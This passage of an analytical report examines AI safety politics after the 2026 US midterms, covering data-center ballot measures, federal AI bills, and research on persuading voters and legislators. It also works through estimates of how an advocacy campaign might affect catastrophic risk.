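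The network aims to have allies in both parties, so losing most of its Republican allies in November was a serious setback. Even so, a federal law will need some Republican votes in the Senate and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Attacks that turn AI into a Democratic cause could make those votes harder to get. Public opinion on COVID-19 split along party lines in 2020, and opinion on AI had begun to do the same by the fall of 2026.

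The two approaches may also help each other, since a Republican who fears attacks for being too close to AI companies has more reason to accept support from Public First. The results gave legislators less reason to fear Leading the Future, which lost its most expensive general election race, in South Carolina. Hashim counts that race as the only competitive one the group entered, while Gage also counts House races in Montana and North Carolina. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

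### Local votes on data centers

The effect of public opinion is much easier to see in local referendums. Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by Bonatesta (2026) for Ballotpedia, an organization that tracks American elections.

| Type of measure | Number | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
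| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement for data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or other steps toward building | 6 | Rejected |
| Review of some developments, including data centers | 1 | Rejected |

The last row shows the industry's only success, which was in Harwood, North Dakota. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and about half were in Ohio. Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year. Two more places, in Arkansas and North Dakota, were due to vote in December.

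Communities usually vote on data centers because a developer has proposed one or because opponents have organized to prevent one, so the measures overrepresent places with a dispute. But opposition was also common nationally, with Gallup finding in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on Mills's panel, noted little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that restricted data centers. This helps explain why the local votes look so different from the elections for Congress, since a referendum lets people oppose a data center without abandoning their party. The nuclear freeze benefited in the same way in 1980, when towns in western Massachusetts approved it in districts that also chose Ronald Reagan.

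### What people objected to

Most of the objections were about the buildings. Voters worried about electricity bills, water and damage to the environment. Bonatesta describes a measure in Grove City, Ohio, that gave residents the right to vote on projects that use over 500,000 gallons of water a day, need over 20 megawatts of power or cover over 50 acres. Neighbors of data centers also complain about noise from fans and generators. These objections would apply equally to data centers that aren't used for AI.

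Other complaints were more directly about AI. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some suspected that companies would use them for surveillance. When Buchanan's firm explained that data centers also support navigation and streaming video, some participants answered that those services already worked fine. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years learning a trade that AI would then take over. The voters Mamo heard from were angrier that they seemed to be losing control of their world than about any one use of AI.

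Persily thinks that warnings from company executives increased public anxiety about AI, and that this anxiety influenced how people saw data centers. If so, concern about AI helped pass the bans, although it is impossible to say how much. None of this suggests that many people voted to prevent human extinction. Campaigners who hope to reduce catastrophic risk are relying on the bans to help, but most people who supported the bans had other reasons.

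### Would fewer data centers lower catastrophic risk?

Companies train the most capable AI models on enormous numbers of computer chips, which need buildings and power. If limits on data center construction slow the growth of computing power, dangerous abilities may arrive later, giving researchers more time to make models safe and governments more time to write rules. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Technology stocks also fell on fears of slower construction, according to Irwin and colleagues.

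The Goldman Sachs figure is a forecast about capacity that limits might affect, and a delayed building still opens eventually. Companies can also move. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the industry planned to add a certain amount of capacity in 12 months and limits blocked 45% of it for as long as the work took. Building the full amount at the reduced rate would take

12 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 22 months

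If companies moved two-thirds of the blocked capacity somewhere else, they would lose only 15%, and the same expansion would take

12 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 14 months

So relocation would cut the delay from about ten months to two.

A developer can easily avoid a ban in one Ohio town by looking for a site in the next county. Statewide limits would be harder to avoid, and more may be coming. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where the industry has been building heavily. But Mamo expects some regions to keep competing for the investment. Companies can also build abroad, and Elon Musk said after the vote that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing".

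Moving data centers abroad could increase the danger if the new host country had weaker laws or poorer protection against model theft, and it would make American safety rules harder to enforce. But relocation is expensive, and few places have enough spare electricity for the largest projects. The wide opposition that Gallup found leaves companies with fewer easy alternatives inside the United States.

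Companies also decide how to use the computing capacity they have. A developer with too few chips could raise prices or limit its services to customers while continuing to train its most advanced model. In that case, limits on data centers would mostly reduce everyday use of AI, and the work most likely to cause a catastrophe would continue. A ban on building a data center also applies whether the center would be used for cancer research or for a dangerous training run.

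Limits could still slow the riskiest work if the shortage lasted and spread across many states. The measures approved in November are too small and local to do that alone. Their larger effect may be political. They show legislators that people will turn out to vote against the industry's plans, and companies might accept safety rules in exchange for permission to build, though there is no evidence of such a bargain yet.

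### Congress up to early December

The main federal proposal on catastrophic risk from AI predates the election. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June 2026. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as a separate bill drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act.

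The FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws but would apply nationally. Its requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A national audit requirement would go beyond the California and New York laws. But the bill would also set uniform standards to avoid differences between states, so it might stop California from adopting stricter rules, including those its legislators are now proposing. Whether the bill would lower catastrophic risk depends partly on what states would have done without it.

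By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. That is weak evidence about how Congress will respond to the election, because the newly elected members do not take office until January 2027.

The outgoing Congress did pass a law that could help the AI industry. On December 3, President Trump signed a bill to speed up approval of power plants and pipelines (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). Supporters presented it as a way to lower energy costs. More power plants could address voters' complaints about electricity bills and make it easier to power data centers.

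### Forecasts for 2027

Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, because Democrats have larger majorities, some Republicans may feel freer to defy Trump, and members of both parties have less reason to fear industry super PACs. Hashim thinks the law could require the most powerful models to pass tests and get government approval before release, and could leave states more freedom to make their own rules. Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition, as some had begun to do before the election.

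The forecast depends on several uncertain steps. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need at least four Republicans to join them. They would also need Trump's signature, since overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump opposed a slowdown in 2026, and an election defeat might make him either more or less willing to compromise.

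Irwin and colleagues predict that Democrats will also split, because those who won had little in common on AI. Some want to stop data centers, while others represent places that want the jobs and tax revenue. In Mills's panel, Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, wanted a new federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release. Mamo admitted that Democrats did not yet have a strong answer even on jobs, the worry he heard most from young workers.

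In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Congresswoman Trahan presents the midterms as a vote for limits on AI and urges Democrats not to wait until 2028. But she was already working on a federal law before the election, so the result did not create that aim. If a strong law passes in 2027, the large Democratic majority will probably have been important, but voters elected it mainly for other reasons. Public worry about AI could still have influenced how the new members used that majority. Their private discussions and the negotiations over the bill would be better evidence of that than the exit polls.

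## Estimating what a campaign to raise concern would achieve

In November 2026, data centers lost almost every local referendum, while AI decided few, if any, races for Congress. This gap fits the results of earlier experiments on American campaigns. Those experiments, together with experiments on legislators and comparisons of decades of polls with the policies that followed, give rough figures for some of the steps between a campaign and a new law. They give no figure for how much the law would reduce risk, so any estimate of a campaign's full effect has to assume some of its most important numbers.

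### Persuading voters

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. In a typical experiment, a campaign lists the voters it wants to persuade, researchers randomly choose which of them it contacts, and both groups later say whom they support. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising. In general elections, contact during the last two months had an average effect of about zero on whom voters supported. The best guess from the earlier experiments is that contact persuades 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure consistent with them is 1 in 175.

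Ballot measures were different. Contact raised support for the campaign's side by an average of 3.2 percentage points among the people it reached. Kalla and Broockman explain the difference by party labels. In a general election, the label tells most voters whom to choose, and by the last weeks they have already heard the arguments they care about. A ballot measure has no label. If a campaign reached a third of the voters, its share of the vote would rise by about one point:

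3.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.1

That effect could decide a close referendum. Contacting voters also seems to change votes in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, but the average effect there is much less certain. So the money AI groups spent on the Bores primary had a better chance of changing votes than the money they spent in November.

Early persuasion tends to fade. In the 2016 Senate race in Ohio, home visits in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points. The effect had disappeared by election day, and visits by the same organization closer to the election had no immediate effect. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, also raised his support, but the gain disappeared within a week. Only four of the studies could test for this pattern, and it appeared in all four.

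These experiments measured support for candidates, and changes in opinion on an issue may last longer. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), the same two researchers found that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers asked people to talk about their own experiences of being judged, which takes more time and skill than delivering a leaflet. Nobody has shown that the effect of a warning about AI lasts as long.

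The experiments also don't measure everything a campaign can do. They compare voters who heard from a campaign with voters who did not, in a race where the candidates' positions are the same for both groups. If a campaign persuades a candidate to promise stricter AI rules, the options change for both groups, so this comparison misses the effect. Kalla and Broockman think such changes could well affect elections.

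### Reaching officials

Legislators seem easier to move than voters, at least on obscure bills. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

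Because of a coding error, a later reanalysis suggested that the total effect was nearly twice as large, with legislators passing the information on to colleagues. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that claim, and the correction does not affect the original result.

*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a similar experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole ran in Michigan. In 2011, a coalition wanted the state to require schools to adopt policies against bullying. A consulting firm telephoned residents, described the bill and offered to connect supporters to their legislator's office. The researchers chose at random which legislators would get calls from these supporters, aiming for 22, 33 or 65 each. Legislators who were due to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Getting 65 calls had no more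 effect than getting 22.

An effect of 12 points on one legislator's vote is much less than 12 points on the chance of a law. Suppose that 20 undecided members of a chamber get calls. The expected gain is

20 × 0.12 = 2.4 votes

which matters only if the bill would otherwise fail by two or three. In California in 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, and the obstacle was the governor.

The effect would probably also be smaller in Washington. Members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that bases a cost-effectiveness model on two experiments of this kind. The 22 calls in Michigan came over two weeks, so they would have been about 1% of a congressional office's messages. The essay still concludes, with weak to moderate confidence, that such campaigns are very cost-effective. Bergan expects weaker effects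 on well-publicized issues that divide the parties. State AI bills in 2025, like the bullying bill, were not that kind of issue, but AI looks less like a quiet subject after the 2026 midterms.

Calls and district polls may work because politicians don't know what their voters think. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 surveys from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, and compared their guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, by more than 20 points on gun control. A likely reason is that conservatives contacted them more. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House.

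If legislators underestimate support for AI rules in the same way, a campaign could change their votes without changing public opinion, by showing them that most voters already support the rules. But legislators may not look at the evidence or learn from it. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online tool showing opinion in their districts. Only 11% opened it in one experiment and 2.3% in another, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents' views afterwards.

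The New Mexico experiment probably worked better because it gave legislators a result about a decision they were about to make. An online tool covering many subjects gives a busy legislator little reason to look. Alexander Furnas has found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures also assume the public agrees with them more than it does, he said in an interview with the Niskanen Center. So an official who is relaxed about AI may assume that voters are too.

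### Does policy follow opinion?

Each of these experiments covered one decision. To see whether policy follows opinion in general, Page and Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979 in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). When both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. The match was closest when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro also found that opinion influenced policy more than policy influenced opinion, although they warned against concluding that democracy works well everywhere.

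Large changes in public opinion are rare. Opinion changed by less than 6 points on 58% of 1,128 repeated American poll questions. A campaign that moved opinion on AI by 20 points would be exceptional, and support for safety rules is already so high that it could hardly rise that much. The issue's salience has much more room to rise than support does.

Three decades later, Page and Martin Gilens reached a gloomier conclusion. Their 2014 paper, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 proposed changes in national policy. For each one, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people richer than 90% of the population, recorded which interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. In a statistical model that included both income groups' support and the interest groups' positions, wealthy people and organized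 interests had substantial influence, and average citizens had almost none.

Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because rich people usually wanted it too. This overlap makes the two groups' influence hard to separate. Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that the method can greatly underestimate the influence of people with middle incomes. In a simpler analysis of the same data, *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those. The rich hardly dominated, but a near tie is still a poor result for a group with far more votes. The 53% figure also doesn't measure how average citizens do against business lobbies. The data cover 1981 to 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource, so they include no proposals about modern AI.

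*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) helps explain how these studies can disagree. It estimated support for 39 policies in each US state. States where more people wanted a policy were more likely to have it, but policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. A rise in support can make a law more likely while the majority still loses, for example if legislators act only once support is overwhelming. Policy matched opinion better on salient issues.

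For AI safety, this means a poll showing 86% support is weak evidence that a law will pass. Winning more supporters would help somewhat, but it would probably help more to make existing supporters care more about the issue, or to divide the industry, as happened when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

### When the public stops asking

If a campaign wins a law, it may also reduce the demand for a stronger one. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to the device that turns off the heating when a room is warm enough. People have some preferred level of policy, P*, and the government provides an actual level, P. The demand for more policy, R, is the gap between them, so

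ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

where Δ means the change from one year to the next. Demand rises when people want more and falls when the government does more.

Wlezien tested this on American defense spending from 1977 to 1991. Pollsters had asked every year whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. Subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little" gives net support for more spending. It rose as Americans came to dislike the Soviet Union more. For each 1% increase in the defense budget, it fell by 2.7 points. A 5% increase would therefore lower it by

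5 × 2.7 = 13.5 points

if nothing else changed. Fifteen years is a short series, but later research found the same pattern for defense in other democracies.

The response to social programs was much weaker. A 1% rise in their total budget lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and people mostly did not react to the budgets of individual programs. Wlezien suggests that they knew less about those budgets, and people can't adjust to government actions they haven't heard about.

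Falling demand for regulation after a law passes is a sign of success if the law does what people wanted, but a problem if they think the law is stronger than it is. American interest in nuclear weapons collapsed after the 1963 test ban, although the arms race continued, and signing a weak AI law could have a similar effect. There is little evidence of this so far. Support for AI safety rules was still very high in September 2026, after three states had passed laws, probably because few people know what those laws require.

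A campaign can prepare for public demand for regulation to fade by seeking a law that governments can tighten without renewed public alarm. The 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act gave regulators lasting power to control chemicals that harm the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol let governments tighten its limits repeatedly. A law that only requires companies to publish their plans gives officials much less power to impose stricter rules later.

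### A worked estimate

None of this research measures how much a campaign about AI would reduce catastrophic risk. A simple calculation can still show what someone would have to believe to expect a reduction. Every input below is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a binding law that the campaign adds | 2 percentage points | Only in part, through effects on voters and legislators |
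| Share of such laws that lower the risk | Half | Only in part, from what companies do after a law passes |
| Cut in the risk from a law that works | One tenth | Hardly at all |
| Catastrophic risk without the law | 1% | Not directly |

If the other half of the laws do nothing, the campaign lowers the risk by

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. This may sound negligible, but if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, it is worth 80,000 lives on average. That is why a small chance of success can attract a funder.

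The result depends heavily on what the unsuccessful laws do. A law could raise the risk by pushing development to less careful companies, for example, or by giving officials false confidence. Germany's closure of its reactors shows that a policy people want for their safety can cost lives. With harmful laws included, the calculation becomes

0.02 × 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × w)

where w is the proportion by which a bad law raises the risk.

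| What the other half of the laws do | Effect of the campaign on the risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Lowers it by 1 in 100,000 |
| Raise the risk by a twentieth | Lowers it by 1 in 200,000 |
| Raise the risk by a tenth | No effect |
| Raise the risk by a fifth | Raises it by 1 in 100,000 |

The size of the estimate varies most with the original risk, because people disagree about that most. The gain in the first row falls to 1 in a million if the risk is 0.1% and rises to 1 in 10,000 if it is 10%. Whether the campaign helps or does harm depends only on the quality of the laws, not on the size of the risk.

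Suppose that bad laws raise the risk by a tenth. A campaign that became twice as good at getting laws passed would still achieve nothing, since the good and bad laws would cancel out. If it instead raised the share of good laws from half to three-quarters, the gain would be

0.02 × 0.01 × (0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.00001

which restores the original 1 in 100,000. A campaign that is indifferent to the content of the law is therefore taking a large gamble.

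Even the first input is harder to measure than it looks. Suppose that a law passes in 20% of legislatures without a campaign and in 22% with one. By the usual standards for experiments (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm), researchers would need about 6,500 legislatures in each group:

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

The number 7.84 comes from those two standards. The United States has only 50 states, which is too few to confirm an effect of 2 points this way. Campaigners can measure whether a message's effect lasts six months or whether calls change votes on an AI bill, and both measurements would narrow the range of plausible guesses.

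### Voters or insiders

People who want governments to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whom to persuade. PauseAI holds public protests to ask for an international pause on the most powerful models. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued that people who depend on good relations with AI companies find it hard to ask for a pause, and that the case for caution already makes sense to most of the public. Wilson, who also wants a mass movement, argues that market pressure will keep companies racing unless voters force governments to intervene.

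Wilson writes that public concern drives government action, "not the other way around". The history of nuclear testing only partly supports this. Kennedy's White House organized a campaign for its own test ban treaty, and educated Americans turned against testing after Eisenhower did. Wilson also reports a pilot study in which 79% of 100 readers said that a short text had made them more worried about AI. The study had no control group, since every reader got one of four texts about the dangers of AI, and 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and family. It also measured the effect immediately, so it provides no evidence of a lasting change.

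The other side prefers to work with officials and experts. Its best argument is that most voters can say they want AI to be safe, but few could say what a law should let an auditor see. A small group of advocates worked out those details for California's SB 53. Norman Cousins did more for the test ban in private meetings than most protesters did by demonstrating. Insiders can also act before an issue becomes popular, when companies and parties have not yet taken fixed positions.

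But access does not guarantee influence. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures. A volunteer advocate for veterans, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association gave randomly chosen legislators information about real bills and budget items. None of the lobbying made legislators more likely to support the proposals in public. In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave some legislators the same briefing that others got from the advocate. The staff member's briefings raised support by about 4 points after adjusting for differences between the bills.

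This suggests that legislators trust someone who works for them more than someone who wants their vote. AI safety groups might therefore achieve more by helping legislatures hire technical staff than by sending lobbyists with reports. However, the bills in the experiments already existed, so the results do not rule out influence at an earlier stage, such as when advocates for SB 53 helped to write the law.

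A group can brief politicians directly and also ask its supporters to write to them, as ControlAI does. A legislator who hears a technical case and then gets 22 calls from constituents has a reason to act and some political cover. No experiment has tested this combination on AI, but the Michigan and New Mexico results make it plausible that it would work.

In the worked estimate, public pressure mainly raises the chance that a law passes, and expert work mainly raises the share of laws that help. The value of each depends on the other, because even a perfect bill does no good unless it passes, and a popular bill that regulates the wrong thing may do harm. Most Americans already support AI safety rules in polls, so getting people to treat the issue as a priority and drafting good bills would probably add more now than another campaign to convince people that AI is dangerous.

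### Waiting for a moment of alarm

A third group would prepare policies now and wait for a crisis to make them possible. Some of them use the term "risk awareness moment" for a point after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not certain. These are measures that politicians would currently find unthinkable or very burdensome, such as monitoring how every large computing center is used.

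A risk awareness moment could follow a "warning shot", meaning an accident that reveals a danger before it becomes a catastrophe, but a book, a film or a steady series of impressive AI models could also bring one about. It can happen to one group and not another. An agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be alarmed, while a national law would require concern among officials and perhaps voters.

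People who use the term don't assume that such a moment will come. AI could improve so fast that the public has no time to react. Even if the public is alarmed enough, governments might lack a workable policy, decide that the benefits of AI justify the danger, or fail to agree with rival countries. Causing alarm early could also backfire by convincing reckless people that AI is worth building.

The earlier cases give this strategy some support. When scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, governments had just signed a convention in Vienna on protecting the ozone layer, and American regulators already had the power to act. Governments agreed on limits within about two years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in six weeks, partly by using surveillance proposals officials had wanted for years. That example is also a warning, since the proposals ready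 in a crisis may be ones someone already wanted for other reasons.

COVID-19 is the main evidence against relying on a crisis to prompt action. Congress did not fund the Biden administration's preparedness plan even while people were dying, and voters reward disaster relief more than prevention. A plan prepared in advance is therefore useful only if someone with power has a reason to adopt it.

The summer of 2026 raised alarm about AI, but it has not yet produced a risk awareness moment in Congress, which by early December had not passed even the FRONTIER Act. Waiting for such a moment is also risky, because the first event frightening enough to change federal policy could be the catastrophe itself. But preparing a policy costs little compared with a national campaign, and it is useful whether the alarm comes from an accident or from campaigners.

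### How a campaign could backfire

Critics of mass campaigns worry, with good reason, that the campaigns will turn AI safety into a party issue. By the fall of 2026, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say that AI was moving too fast. If party labels make voters hard to persuade in general elections, AI campaigners will also find persuasion harder once each party has a known position. Campaigners can answer that President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may explain the gap better than anything they did. Republicans and Democrats also voted alike on local data centers, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. Opinion on AI is therefore not yet as divided as opinion on COVID-19 became, but groups that attack mostly Republicans increase the risk that it will be.

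The argument about China is that American rules would let Chinese companies catch up, and that talking about how powerful AI could become encourages everyone to race. Mentioning a Soviet advantage more than halved support for the nuclear freeze, so the first claim could greatly reduce support for a campaign. PauseAI responds by asking for an international agreement that would bind both countries. Compliance would be difficult to verify. Countries could detect each other's atmospheric nuclear tests from outside, but while they can see a large data center from space, they can't see what its chips are doing. A national law that only required tests and audits would slow American companies much less than a pause, so the claim that Chinese companies would catch up is weaker against it.

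There is some evidence that warnings can encourage developers. In February 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the subject and helping DeepMind get funding. Those warnings reached founders and investors when few people took the technology seriously. By 2026 every large government and technology company knew that AI was valuable, so they would learn little from a campaign aimed at voters.

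A campaign may also lose credibility if it predicts a disaster that does not happen. The case for wider rules on CFCs weakened when scientists lowered their early estimates of ozone loss, and fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated. But neither setback was permanent, since the ozone hole revived concern about CFCs and the federal guidelines on DNA research lasted for decades. In 2023, well-known researchers called for a six-month pause in AI development and did not get one. Pew's measure of general concern has hardly changed since August 2023, so they do not seem to have lost credibility with the public. Campaigners can reduce this risk by explaining how a disaster could happen without predicting when.

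The most serious objection to raising concern is that it could lead to violence, because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may think attacking its staff is justified. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a person previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. PauseAI and other groups reject violence, and most people who fear a catastrophe never threaten anyone. One incident cannot show whether warnings about extinction make attacks more likely.

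The likely political effect of violence is better known. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) studied protests by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests became 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more Democratic in presidential elections. Using rainfall much as the Tea Party study did, Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points toward the Republicans. The usual doubts about using rainfall this way apply, and an attack by one person is different from a riot. But politicians who want to ignore warnings about AI could do so more easily if they could associate the warnings with violence. Campaigns that talk about extinction therefore have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to repeat that they oppose violence and to exclude people who threaten it.
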